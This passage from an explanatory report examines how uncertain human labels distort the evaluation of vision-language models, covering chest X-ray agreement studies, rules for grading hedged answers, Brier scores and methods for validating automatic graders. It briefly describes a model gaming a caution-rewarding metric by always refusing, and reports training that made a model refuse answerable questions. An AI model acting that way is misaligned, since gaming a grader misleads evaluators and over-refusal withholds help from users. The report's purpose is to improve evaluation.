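In each of these reversals, the models differed in a tendency whose scoring was affected by the label problems, such as saying "yes" readily or reporting objects that labellers usually skip. The overall share of bad labels is a poor predictor of such reversals. ImageNet-Hard has a larger share than POPE, but its model ranking changed less.

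### Why does doubt make experts look like guessers?

Even if bad labels don't favour any model, they shrink the measured gap between models, as rater mistakes do, and very unreliable labels can almost close it. Suppose one model correctly answers 90% of a set of yes/no questions about photos and another answers 70% correctly, but only 60% of the labels are right. A model scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong. If the models' mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, the first model scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% and the second scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%, so the measured gap is four points instead of 20.

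Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, apply a similar idea to experts. Many tests take the majority vote of several experts as the right answer. Elangovan and colleagues define p as the chance that another expert from the same group agrees with that majority, and take it to be 0.6 if three of five experts said "yes". The new expert's expected accuracy is also p, because the test counts an answer as right when it matches the majority.

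F1 also depends on how common "yes" answers are. Let m be the share of N questions to which the majority said "yes". On average, the expert will produce:

- m × N × p true positives
- m × N × (1 − p) false negatives
- (1 − m) × N × (1 − p) false positives

The last two add up to N × (1 − p), because every disagreement with the majority is one or the other. F1 is equal to 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives), and N cancels out:

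expected F1 = 2mp ÷ (2mp + 1 − p)

| | "Yes" on 50% of questions | "Yes" on 10% | "Yes" on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Expert, low agreement (p = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Expert, high agreement (p = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

When answers are evenly split, an expert scores 40 percentage points above a coin flip if agreement is high, but only ten points above it if agreement is low. An expert with a p of 0.6 has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 questions. If the condition is rare, F1 is low even for an expert who agrees with colleagues nine times out of ten.

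### Does this happen with real images?

Elangovan and colleagues tested the idea on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had each judged 500 X-rays for nine findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and their majority vote was the reference answer. Three other radiologists had judged the same X-rays. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini (2.5, 3 and 3.1) the same yes/no questions, then sorted the results by how strongly the five reference radiologists agreed.

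The three other radiologists had a lower average F1 on X-rays where the five radiologists split three to two than on those where all five agreed. Across all nine findings, it fell from 0.71 to 0.55. Without the four findings that were rare among the unanimous X-rays, it fell from 0.89 to 0.63. Comparing 0.89 with 0.55 would overstate the drop, because the first figure covers only five findings and the second covers all nine.

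Accuracy is a clearer measure because it doesn't depend on the share of "yes" answers in the same way. The table shows the published accuracy averaged over the nine findings, with each weighted equally.

| | All five agree | Three to two |
|---|---|---|
| Three other radiologists | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 | 85% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 85% | 59% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63% | 48% |

The radiologists' 63% is close to the 60% that the coin model predicts. Their lead over Gemini 3 shrinks from ten points to three, so on the disputed X-rays alone, Gemini 3 would look almost as good as a radiologist. Their lead over Gemini 2.5 halves.

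GPT-5.1 is an exception, because it trails the radiologists by 12 points in both columns. On the disputed X-rays, it did especially badly on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), agreeing with the majority only about a third of the time. Its scores imply that it said "yes" to more than 80% of these X-rays, while the majority said "yes" to about 30%. Uncertain labels can hide differences in skill, but a model that strongly tends to say "yes" will still score badly if the majority mostly says "no".

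The most striking result was for support devices, meaning medical equipment such as tubes and pacemakers. When all five reference radiologists agreed, the other three radiologists had an F1 of 0.98, while Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 both had 0.76. When the five split three to two, the other three radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, slightly below Gemini 3 (0.75) and GPT-5.1 (0.74).

But there were only 50 disputed X-rays for this finding, and the majority saw a device in 58% of them. Answering "yes" for all 50 would give an F1 of 0.73, about the same as the radiologists' and models' scores. In accuracy, the radiologists still led Gemini 3 by five points and GPT-5.1 by seven, down from 26. With only 50 X-rays, chance could easily produce a difference of that size in either direction. So the radiologists' lead shrank a great deal, but there is little evidence that the models overtook them.

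The choice of measure also affects the comparison between models. Elangovan and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 appears better than the stronger Gemini 3 on disputed X-rays, with an average F1 of 0.59 against 0.53. Most of that difference comes from one finding, an enlarged outline of the heart and the structures around it, which Gemini 3 almost never reported. Without that finding, the two averages are about equal. In accuracy, Gemini 3 still leads on the disputed X-rays, by 13 points compared with 22 on the unanimous ones.

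The text tests in the same study have much larger samples. In one of them, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 5,759 pairs with unanimous labels, a Claude Sonnet model beat a Mistral model by 20 percentage points (89% to 69%). On 1,599 pairs where only three of the five agreed, the Claude model's lead was 11 points (61% to 50%).

Another comparison, on about 200,000 mammogram screenings, is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The researchers had no independent doctor to compare with the AI system, so they simulated one by picking at random from the votes that had set the reference answer. Where the original doctors agreed, this simulated doctor was bound to score 100%.

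### Is uncertainty the only difference between the groups?

X-rays that divide radiologists can differ from the others in how often a condition appears, as well as in how ambiguous they are. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the radiologists' F1 was two points higher than Gemini 3's over all 500 X-rays (0.68 against 0.66) and 35 points higher on the 162 unanimous ones. Uncertainty may not explain all of that increase, because enlarged hearts were also much rarer in the unanimous X-rays. All five radiologists saw one in only six of those X-rays, while the majority saw one in about half of the 142 disputed ones.

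With six positive cases, a few false alarms can sharply lower F1. The radiologists led in accuracy by seven points on the unanimous X-rays and by three on the disputed ones. Part of the change in the F1 gap therefore comes from how rare the finding was. For this reason, Elangovan and colleagues include m in their formula and recommend publishing it for every level of agreement.

The disputed images may also be harder to read. A faint tube could make the reference radiologists disagree and also make a skilled reader less accurate about what is really in the patient. The coin model can't separate this real loss of accuracy from the effect of an unreliable answer key. Separating the two would require better evidence, such as a later scan or the patient's records.

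This problem comes from treating the majority's answer as the truth. Elangovan and colleagues do so deliberately, and say that their model is for subjective questions whose answer is whatever most experts would say. That suits the teddy bear better than a support device, which the patient either had or didn't. If three radiologists overlook a tube that two others see, the test marks a model wrong for correctly reporting it. A low score on disputed images therefore shows that a model disagrees with the majority, but not how much of that disagreement is error.

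Five votes also give only a rough measure of agreement. With two options, at least three of the five radiologists must choose the same one, so the recorded agreement can't fall below 60%. If all five chose by tossing a coin, they would split three to two 62.5% of the time, split four to one about 31% of the time, and agree completely about 6% of the time. Some X-rays in the higher-agreement groups may therefore be harder to read than their votes indicate, and some in the lowest group may be fairly clear cases on which two radiologists made mistakes.

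It is also possible for a model to score higher than p. Elangovan and colleagues write that the expected accuracy of any classifier is in line with the uncertainty of the labels, but their model only describes an expert who votes like the others. If experts differ mainly in their thresholds, someone with a middle threshold will side with the majority more often than a typical member of the group. For edema (fluid in the lungs), Gemini 3 agreed with the majority on 75% of 76 disputed X-rays, compared with 60% for the other radiologists. Chance may explain some of that difference, since this was one of many comparisons. If the difference is real, it shows that Gemini 3 was good at predicting close votes, but not necessarily that it was better at finding edema.

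## How should a hedged answer or a refusal to guess be graded?

The radiologists and models in those tests had to answer "yes" or "no". A model's free-form answer can also be "There may be a bicycle behind the fence" or "I can't tell what is behind the fence". Before grading such answers, an evaluator has to decide whether to judge them by what is true of the scene or by what the image supports.

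Whether an answer is correct can differ from whether it is reasonable given the image. If the smear by the fence really was a bicycle, a model that confidently reported one was right, but only by luck. If it was a pram, "there may be a bicycle" could still have been a sensible judgement, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is not necessarily a mistake when the day stays dry.

Raters who have only the photo can judge support but not always truth.

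### What do SHEEP's raters mark?

Mickus and colleagues ask whether the image supports a claim, so their raters generally mark claims that nobody can verify from it. For example, they should highlight "teacher" in "The man is a teacher" unless the picture makes his job very clear, such as by showing him in front of a class. Inference is fine if the clues are visible. "He looks sad because he lost his job" passes if the picture shows the man with a sad face, a termination notice and a box of office belongings.

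The rule for hedges is less clear. In their main text, Mickus and colleagues call expressions of uncertainty desirable and say that raters should not mark them. The instructions that raters received are narrower, and have them leave a phrase such as "it might be" unmarked but then "evaluate whether the underlying claim is visually supported".

Raters could interpret the underlying claim in "There might be a bicycle behind the fence" in two ways. If a rater takes it to be "there is a bicycle", the smear doesn't support it, so the rater highlights "bicycle" and the model gains nothing by hedging. If a rater takes it to be "this could be a bicycle", the smear does support it. But then almost any hedged claim would pass, including "this might be a beach in Thailand" for any tropical beach. The guidelines give no example of a hedged claim that the image leaves open, so two careful raters could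 disagree without either breaking the rules.

Mickus and colleagues preselected answers with an automatic grader that used a different definition of hallucination. Its prompt describes hallucinations as statements that contradict the image and doesn't mention hedging. By that definition, even an answer that calls the smear a bicycle without hedging could pass, because the smear doesn't contradict it.

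### What if the answer is missing by design?

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made it easier to judge whether an image supports an answer by generating images without the requested detail. Their dataset, Ghost-100, has 600 synthetic images in six categories, such as a badge with an illegible name or a clock without hands. Each image comes with five prompts. The mildest asks whether the name or time is clearly visible, and the strongest demands the name or time "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

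Three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 each gave 3,000 answers. People decided which answers were hallucinations and discussed any disagreements. Refusals passed, as did answers that noted the missing detail or expressed appropriate uncertainty. Answers that included a made-up specific name or time failed.

All three models hallucinated much more often with the second prompt than with the first. The first prompt is a yes/no question to which "no" is a passing answer, while the second asks the model to transcribe the text, so tone may not be the main reason for the increase. Stronger prompts after that did not always raise the hallucination rate, which fell at the third prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B, at the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B and at the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6.

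*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, tested nine models on 800 images, using fixed rules instead of human verdicts. Between the mildest and strongest prompts, Qwen3-VL-8B's hallucination rate rose from 21.4% to 37.6%, while InternVL2.5-8B's stayed between 14.1% and 14.6%. Gemma-4-E4B-IT's peaked at 13.5% with the third prompt and fell to 0.1% with the fifth. Even in purpose-made images, the detail meant to be missing may sometimes be present. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the images, only 717 of the 800 met the design requirements, but the reported rates cover all 800.

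The pass rule also leaves raters to decide which uncertainty is "appropriate". One model said that a badge was not clearly readable but that the name seemed to start with "Nat", which both admits doubt and makes a guess. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the severity of each answer from 1 to 5. A hedged guess scores 3 on that scale, which they describe as emerging hallucination. In the follow-up, "maybe it says John" also scores 3, and the summary of the severity scores counts 3 and above as hallucinated. A hedged guess can therefore satisfy the pass rule and still be counted as hallucinated in the severity scores.

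Refusals can pass for the wrong reason, too. When asked for the name on the same badge with the strongest prompt, the model declined on privacy grounds, which doesn't show that it recognized the name as unreadable. *HumblePRM* (2026) counts a refusal only if the model cites insufficient visual evidence. By this measure, a model trained with feedback on its reasoning steps succeeded on 62% of 931 questions, up from 49% before the training. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) also has an automatic grader check whether the model correctly identifies what evidence is missing, such as a clear view of the area behind the fence.

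### How do the rules grade the same four answers?

Many tests only count right answers, so "I can't tell" scores the same as a wrong answer. Tests usually grade a hedged answer as if the model had been sure. The grading prompt in *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with physics videos, counts a model as having answered if it hedges but still commits to an answer.

The table applies the three rules to the smear.

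| Answer | SHEEP | Ghost-100 | Accuracy if there was a bicycle | Accuracy if there was none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a bicycle" | Hallucination | Hallucination | Right | Wrong |
| "There may be a bicycle" | Depends on how the rater reads the claim | Passes if the rater finds the doubt appropriate | Right | Wrong |
| "I can't tell" | No hallucination | Passes | Wrong | Wrong |
| "There is no bicycle" | Generally a hallucination | Passes under the follow-up's rule | Wrong | Right |

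Grading by accuracy rewards guessing. A model that thinks a picture is unlikely to contain a bicycle can say "no" and will usually be right, but it never earns a point for saying "I can't tell." The model also has no reason to hedge, because "is" and "may be" get the same grade.

Under SHEEP's rule, "I can't tell" is the only one of the four answers that is clearly safe. The Ghost-100 rule favours any expression of doubt. The follow-up also includes questions about objects, and it passes a plain "no" because the objects are supposed to be absent. Applied to the smear, that rule would reward a "no" even though the image gives no more support for it than for a confident "yes".

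### Why not reward every hedge?

An honest hedge helps users decide when to check an answer. A blind person who hears "there may be a bicycle" can take another photo or ask someone, but has no reason to do so after hearing "there is a bicycle". If both answers get the same grade, developers have little incentive to make a model's hedges reflect its uncertainty.

However, a model like the silent one that Gunjal and colleagues describe can exploit a rule that rewards caution. A model that always replied "I can't tell" would have a hallucination rate of 0% on Ghost-100, because none of the dataset's questions can be answered from the image.

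Evaluators can prevent this by including answerable questions. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a test, MM-UPD, that pairs solvable questions with unsolvable ones. If a model has to handle both correctly to earn a point, refusing everything earns nothing. Evaluators can also report the share of refusals that were justified (precision) and the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused (recall). *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) does this for spatial questions, and none of the models it tests exceeds 55% on both.

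When the evidence is incomplete, though, a hedged guess is sometimes better than a refusal. If a cycle helmet hangs on the fence, "probably a bicycle" is more useful than "I can't tell". *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a test of 1,721 questions about short videos. The expected response is a definite answer when the video settles the question, a hedged guess when visible clues narrow it down, and a refusal when nothing visible helps.

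They tested ten models, including two released in 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With an ordinary prompt, every model gave a definite answer to at least 92.8% of the questions that called for a guess. A prompt that explicitly allowed guesses and refusals helped some models much more than others. With that prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a suitable hedged guess on 49.8% of these questions, but Qwen3-VL-8B did so on only 1.6% and refused 51.3%.

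Zhang and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 546 questions. The training differed only on the 147 questions that called for a guess, where one copy learned to refuse and the other to say "Probably X, because C". The copy trained to refuse did so on 91.6% of the test questions that called for a guess, but it also refused 15.7% of the answerable ones, up from 2.7% before training. The copy trained to guess made suitable guesses 40.4% of the time and refused only 2.1% of the answerable questions, though it hedged some answers it should have stated plainly. Training a model to treat partial evidence as no evidence can therefore make it less useful even when the evidence is complete.

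This approach still needs people to decide which response is appropriate for each question. Two annotators agreed on 57 of 60 questions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The approach also doesn't distinguish a "probably" that means 55% from one that means 95%.

### Can a probability replace the hedge?

An evaluator can ask for a number instead, such as the probability that there is a bicycle behind the fence. The usual way to grade such numbers is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For a yes/no question:

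Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if there was a bicycle and 0 if there wasn't. Lower scores are better. An answer of 95% scores 0.0025 if there was a bicycle and 0.9025 if there wasn't. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Suppose a test has 100 photos. In 80 of them, anyone can see whether there is a bicycle. The other 20 show smears, and 12 of those are really bicycles.

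| Model | Score on 80 clear photos | Score on 20 smears | Score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right and certain on clear photos, says 100% for every smear | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Right and certain on clear photos, says 60% for every smear | 0 | 0.24 | 0.048 |

Hedging everything gives the worst score because it adds a penalty of 0.25 for every photo that the model could have judged correctly. Bluffing gives a smaller total penalty than that, but a larger one than admitting doubt about the smears. Accuracy would not show the difference between bluffing and admitting doubt, because if 60% counts as a "yes", the bluffing model and the honest one both get 92 photos right.

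The Brier score rewards honesty in general, not just in this example. If the real chance of a bicycle is q and the model says p, its expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The q(1 − q) term comes from the uncertainty in the picture, so the model can only reduce (p − q)², which is zero when p equals the real chance, q. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. For the smears, where q is 60%, an answer of 95% adds 0.1225 to the expected score, while an answer of 50% adds only 0.01.

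Models may not be good at stating these probabilities. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier research in which vision-language models were severely overconfident about their answers. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model looked for a microphone in the same picture under five prompts. It answered "absent" three times and "present" twice, each time with a confidence of 95. If there was no microphone, as the design intended, its average Brier score was about 0.36, worse than if it had always said 50%. Some of the prompts told it to answer "present" when in doubt, which might explain why its answer changed but not why its confidence stayed the same.

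### What does the Brier score still need from raters?

Grading a hedged answer or a refusal to guess requires knowing the correct answer. *MVC-Bench* (2026), which tests medical models, defines the score as a comparison with the true label, and nobody has a true label for a smear they can't identify.

If the evaluator drops the 20 smears, the bluffing model and the honest one both score 0, because they differ only on those photos. If raters have to guess and call every smear a bicycle, the bluffing model still scores 0, but the honest one gets a worse score of 0.032. Forced choice again favours the model that guesses as people do.

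Bounds can help here, as they did for error rates. The bluffing model's score on all 100 photos is between 0 and 0.20, and the honest model's is between 0.032 and 0.072, depending on how many smears are bicycles. The bluffing model does better only if more than 16 of the 20 are bicycles. So the evaluator can compare the two models without identifying every smear, but needs evidence about roughly how many are bicycles.

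Label errors especially penalize confident models. Suppose a photo shows a scooter that COCO labels as a motorcycle, and a model correctly gives "motorcycle" a 1% chance. Its penalty is 0.98, almost four times the penalty for giving 50%. Vague categories also make probabilities ambiguous, because 60% for "bear" could reflect uncertainty about what the object is or about whether a teddy bear counts.

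As with d′, evaluators can get known outcomes by degrading clear images. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports Brier scores for both clean and degraded images. But artificial blur may not resemble the bad framing, poor light and hidden objects that make real photos hard to judge.

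## Can uncertain human labels validate an automatic grader?

Evaluators often have an automatic grader apply whatever rule they choose for hedges and refusals. They check whether they can trust the grader by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on a small sample.

To check an automatic grader, evaluators usually have several people judge each output, reduce those judgements to one label, typically by majority vote, and count how often the grader gives the same label. Evaluators choosing among several graders pick the one that matches these labels most often.

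*MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that take images and text point out flaws in what they are given. To check the automatic grading, the researchers had three graduate students judge a sample of 180 questions, then compared the students' majority vote with the combined verdict of three automatic graders. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 and 0.71 on two parts of the test. The researchers call the grading reliable because both values exceed the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement.

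A high overall agreement rate can hide more frequent disagreement on hard cases. In *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a test with scientific diagrams, the grader matched the majority of three raters on 97.5% of answers. Judging by the published figures, it disagreed with the majority on five of 200 answers, and four of those five were among the 70 answers in the most subjective part. The same grader would have had a lower agreement rate on a sample with more such answers.

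### What if both answers are reasonable?

A majority vote produces a single "correct" label even for the smear behind the fence. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how this affects the choice of grader. They first titled their paper *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* and later renamed it *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice with response sets, in which a rater marks every option that is reasonable. If the options are "present" and "absent", there are three possible response sets: only "present", only "absent", or both. They call a task underspecified when it has more possible response sets than options, as this one does. A rater who finds both answers reasonable cannot express that in a single vote.

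Suppose a model claims that each of 100 photos contains a bicycle. Forty plainly show one, forty plainly don't, and twenty show a smear that every rater thinks could reasonably be labeled "present" or "absent." When the raters have to choose, they label the smears "absent," perhaps because they don't want to confirm something they can't make out.

The evaluator tries two graders. The first interprets every photo as people do, but when either "present" or "absent" would be reasonable, it answers "present". The second misses ten of the forty clearly visible bicycles and treats every smear as definitely "absent".

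| | People | Careful grader | Careless grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 plain bicycles | Present | Present | Present for 30, absent for 10 |
| 40 photos without a bicycle | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 20 smears, forced choice | Absent | Present | Absent |
| 20 smears, response set | Both | Both | Absent |
| Agreement with people, forced choice | | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa, forced choice | | 0.62 | 0.78 |
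| Same response set as people | | 100% | 70% |

Under forced choice, the careless grader scores higher, even after correction for chance agreement, because the twenty matches it gains on the smears outweigh its ten mistakes about clearly visible bicycles.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend instead comparing the share of people's response sets that include each option with the share of the grader's that do. For each photo, the evaluator squares the difference for each option and adds the squares. The grader's error is the average of these sums over all the photos. The careful grader's error is 0. The careless grader's sum is 1 for each smear, because it never includes "present", and 2 for each missed bicycle, because it is wrong about both options. Its error is (20 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 100 = 0.4.

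The choice of grader also affects the hallucination rate. The response sets of people and of the careful grader each give 40 hallucinations if the evaluator counts only claims for which "present" is unreasonable, and 60 if the evaluator counts every claim for which "absent" is reasonable. The careless grader's response sets give 70 under both rules.

The careful grader keeps this advantage only if the evaluator also asks it for response sets during the real grading. If it had to give one answer per claim, it would report 40 hallucinations under either rule. Under the stricter rule, that is further from 60 than the careless grader's 70. Low agreement under forced choice can therefore be a useful warning that a grader settles doubtful cases in a way the evaluator doesn't want. But the evaluator can't tell from the agreement figure alone whether the grader is doing that or failing to notice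 bicycles.

### How does an impression become a vote?

Guerdan and colleagues break a recorded vote down into three parts. A person first has a genuine interpretation, meaning the response set they would consistently give after looking carefully. A lapse of attention may then change it. Finally, if the format allows only one answer, the person has to pick one from whatever remains. In their notation, for a single photo:

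O = F(Eθ\*)

θ\* lists the share of people with each genuine response set. E contains the chances that a lapse turns one response set into another, F contains the chances that someone with a given response set picks each option, and O lists the shares of votes that the evaluator records.

In a hypothetical example, 10% of people who look carefully at a smear in a picture would mark only "present", 30% only "absent" and 60% both. But one in ten of those who would mark both overlooks the faint curve of a wheel and marks only "absent". When forced to choose one answer, two thirds of the people who still find both reasonable pick "absent".

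| | Only "present" | Only "absent" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine interpretation | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| After lapses | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| After forced choice | 28% | 72% | Not available |

The evaluator labels the photo "absent" by a large majority, although 70% of people would have accepted "present" after a careful look.

Many other situations could have produced the same votes. Perhaps 28% of people were sure there was a bicycle and 72% were sure there was none, or perhaps everyone found both answers reasonable and 28% happened to pick "present". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without lapses, an evaluator can recover the response sets from the votes only if the task is fully specified, with one option for each response set. More raters would make the estimate of 28% more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

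To estimate how many people accept "present", the evaluator needs one more number, which Guerdan and colleagues call β. It is the chance that someone who picked the negative answer would have included the positive one in their response set. In the example, half of the "absent" votes came from people who had found both answers reasonable, so β is 0.5:

share accepting "present" = 28% + 0.5 × 72% = 64%

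This undoes the effect of forced choice. The remaining gap of six points, between 64% and 70%, comes from the lapses.

Guerdan and colleagues assume in their model that people with the same response set for a photo have the same chance of picking each option, and that every rater is equally likely to lapse. They acknowledge that real raters may be less uniform. Ana and Ben would probably not fit the model, because their thresholds differ.

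### What does the usual method cost?

All of the paper's experiments used text. In its first version, five commercial language models graded the toxicity of online comments. On this single task, the grader selected with common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected with response sets.

A later version covers 11 tasks, such as judging whether a summary is factually consistent with an article or whether one sentence follows from another. Eight language models, mostly from 2024, graded each item ten times in each format. Guerdan and colleagues then calculated how much worse the grader with the highest agreement would perform at its eventual job than the best grader for that job. The two jobs they considered were deciding which outputs to filter out and estimating how many outputs have a property such as toxicity.

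Guerdan and colleagues measured how graders settle doubtful cases by giving the same models both formats. The graders differed widely. When they judged whether summaries were fluent, for example, their β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53.

Measures based on majority votes, including raw agreement and kappa, led to poor choices even when people's β was small. Measures that compare the full distribution of forced votes did better. The best of them did almost as well as the response-set measure until people's β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, and then fell behind.

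Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent. One measure based on shares of forced votes ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, but choosing it would have added 28 percentage points to the estimate's error. The usual method sometimes picks the grader that does the job best, as Cohen's kappa did on SNLI, one of the sentence tasks. The summary of the final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, gives an example in which the best grader, o3-Mini, ranks only fourth under forced choice.

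The size of these losses is less certain than it looks, because the existing datasets contained only forced votes. Guerdan and colleagues therefore simulated people's response sets by trying different values of β over the range they had found in the graders. They used the same β for every item in a task. For photos, a β of 0.3 would mean that three in ten people who see a plainly empty street would also accept "present". β should instead be close to zero for clear photos and much higher for smears.

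The simulated response sets also define grader performance, so a measure based on the same sets has a built-in advantage in predicting it. For the toxicity task, the researchers selected comments with low agreement, so an ordinary sample might show a smaller loss.

Raters' lapses can also make the worse grader look better. The summary of the final version states that even hastily collected response sets rank graders reliably, but the proof requires that people's errors do not favour the worse grader strongly enough to reverse the order. The simulation of lapses met this condition because it generated the differences between graders at random. With images, people and graders may well miss the same things. If hurried raters overlook small bicycles, a grader that also overlooks them will look better than one that finds them.

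### Is there a direct test with images?

A direct test would collect response sets from people looking at unclear photos and check whether these sets lead to a better choice of grader than forced votes do. No such test seems to have been published, but several studies with images or mixed media address parts of the question.

*Modality Maturity Index* (2026) found that an automatic grader agreed with people 70.8% of the time overall but 66.5% of the time on images, the lowest rate for any kind of material tested. The researchers checked a small sample of disagreements and found that some were plain mistakes by the grader. The agreement figures don't show how many of the others came from unclear images or from different ways of resolving uncertainty.

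*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) gives a clearer sign of such differences. Two people each labelled about 100 claims, and several models graded the same claims. The models agreed less with one of them, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this person considered supported. The researchers think GPT-5.2 applied a stricter rule to borderline claims that the person accepted. However, the two people labelled mostly different claims, so one sample may have been harder to judge.

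Agreement between a person and a grader also depends on what the person is asked. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), one person checked whether a grader's decisions were acceptable and approved 718 out of 719. When an image is unclear, a person asked this can approve either verdict, so agreement should be higher than if they had to label the image first. Seeing the grader's decision first may also raise agreement. The only case recorded as ambiguous was a blank answer, so the check provides little evidence about unclear images.

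*In the Eye of the Beholder* is the closest match to Guerdan and colleagues' experiments because it uses items from SNLI. The same five people judged a statement against a caption and later against the photo the caption described. They could call the statement definitely true, definitely false, or neither. Disagreement was lower with the photo for 63 of the 225 statements and higher for 85.

The models did much worse with photos than with captions. InternVL3.5-4B, for example, matched the majority on 91.4% of the statements when it had the caption, but on only 54.8% when it had the photo. Good agreement on a text task is therefore weak evidence that a model can grade claims about images. The gap may be smaller on other statements, because the researchers chose statements that the captions left open but many of the photos settled.

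Raters were also fairly confident when they disagreed. Their average confidence was 4.76 on a six-point scale for photos that split them three to two, compared with 5.41 when all five agreed. If most of them considered only their own answer reasonable, their response sets would closely match their forced votes, and collecting the sets would change little. But confidence is only indirect evidence of that, because someone can be confident that "neither" is the best answer and still find "definitely true" reasonable.

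When people interpret something differently, choosing the grader that agrees with most of them excludes graders with the minority view. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) makes this point about Thai law essays, using a contested answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. A grader that shared the first examiner's reading would agree poorly with the panel's average, so the evaluator would reject it. Similarly, if two of three raters count a teddy bear as a bear, a grader that excludes toys loses points. Response sets would not settle which reading is right, because that depends on what the evaluator means by "bear".

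### Would a "maybe" option solve the problem?

Uncertain human labels can validate an automatic grader if raters must choose "maybe" whenever both "present" and "absent" are reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues recommend where possible. Each of the three response sets ("present" only, "absent" only, or both) then has its own option, so a single vote loses no information. In the example with 100 photos, people would agree with the careful grader on all 100 and with the careless grader on only 70.

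This depends on all raters using "maybe" the same way. If the instructions don't define it, one rater may choose it when both answers are reasonable and another only when the photo is unrecognisable. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* reports that ratings of image labels varied with the raters' locale, the name of the label and the task's framing. Instructions that discourage "unsure" also push raters to choose a definite answer despite their doubts.

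The evaluator then has to keep the "maybe" answers. Without the 20 smears, the careful grader in the example would still score higher, with 100% agreement against 87.5%, but the evaluator would learn nothing about how either grader handles unclear photos. Mickus and colleagues used a more generous rule that accepts any label chosen by at least one rater. This rule keeps the unclear cases but may also accept a label that a rater chose by mistake.

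"Maybe" works less well when there are more options. With n options, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty response sets. If raters have to say whether the smear is a bicycle, a pram or a bin, there are seven. A single "maybe" would cover the four that contain more than one option, so someone who has ruled out the bin would give the same answer as someone who has ruled out nothing. A five-point scale has 31 response sets. Guerdan and colleagues had five-point ratings for the summaries, but reduced them to two categories because there were only eight ratings per summary.

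Evaluators who already have forced votes may not have to start again. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both a forced vote and a response set for each item in a small sample, then using these pairs to estimate β. In their simulations, about 100 pairs worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. But those simulations used the same β for every item in a task. If only 5% of an evaluator's photos are unclear, a random sample of 100 will contain about five unclear photos, too few to estimate how people vote on them. The evaluator would need to include extra unclear photos and estimate β for them separately.

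## What ways of collecting judgements reduce the uncertainty?

An evaluator who needs more unclear photos can blur clear ones. The originals show what is in each picture, which solves the problem of the smear that nobody can identify. They don't help with the teddy bear, because raters need a rule about toys to judge it, so the best remedy depends on why the raters are unsure.

| Why raters are unsure or disagree | What the evaluator can change | What can still go wrong |
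|---|---|---|
| The image lacks detail | Get a clear original, another view or a record of the scene | The unclear image may still not support a true claim |
| The category is vague | Write a rule | Some cases fall outside the rule |
| Seeing the model's claim sways them | Have them judge the image first | They may overlook things nobody asked about |
| They have different thresholds | Measure each rater on known cases | The known cases may be easier than the real ones |
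| Their attention lapses | Add raters where votes are split | Everyone may miss the same thing |

### Using scenes with known contents

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tests models on damaged copies of COCO photos, using questions with a fixed list of possible answers. For a question like "What color is the bus?", the object's name must appear only once in the image's labels, and the object must have exactly one of eleven colours. The researchers then blur the photo evenly, smear it sideways, or crop it until only 25% or 5% of the object is visible. They chose these levels before running any model, so they couldn't pick the ones that gave the most striking results.

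Making damaged copies of an image takes little labelling, because one label applies to every copy. But a wrong label also carries over to every copy, and artificial blur may not resemble the damage in real photos.

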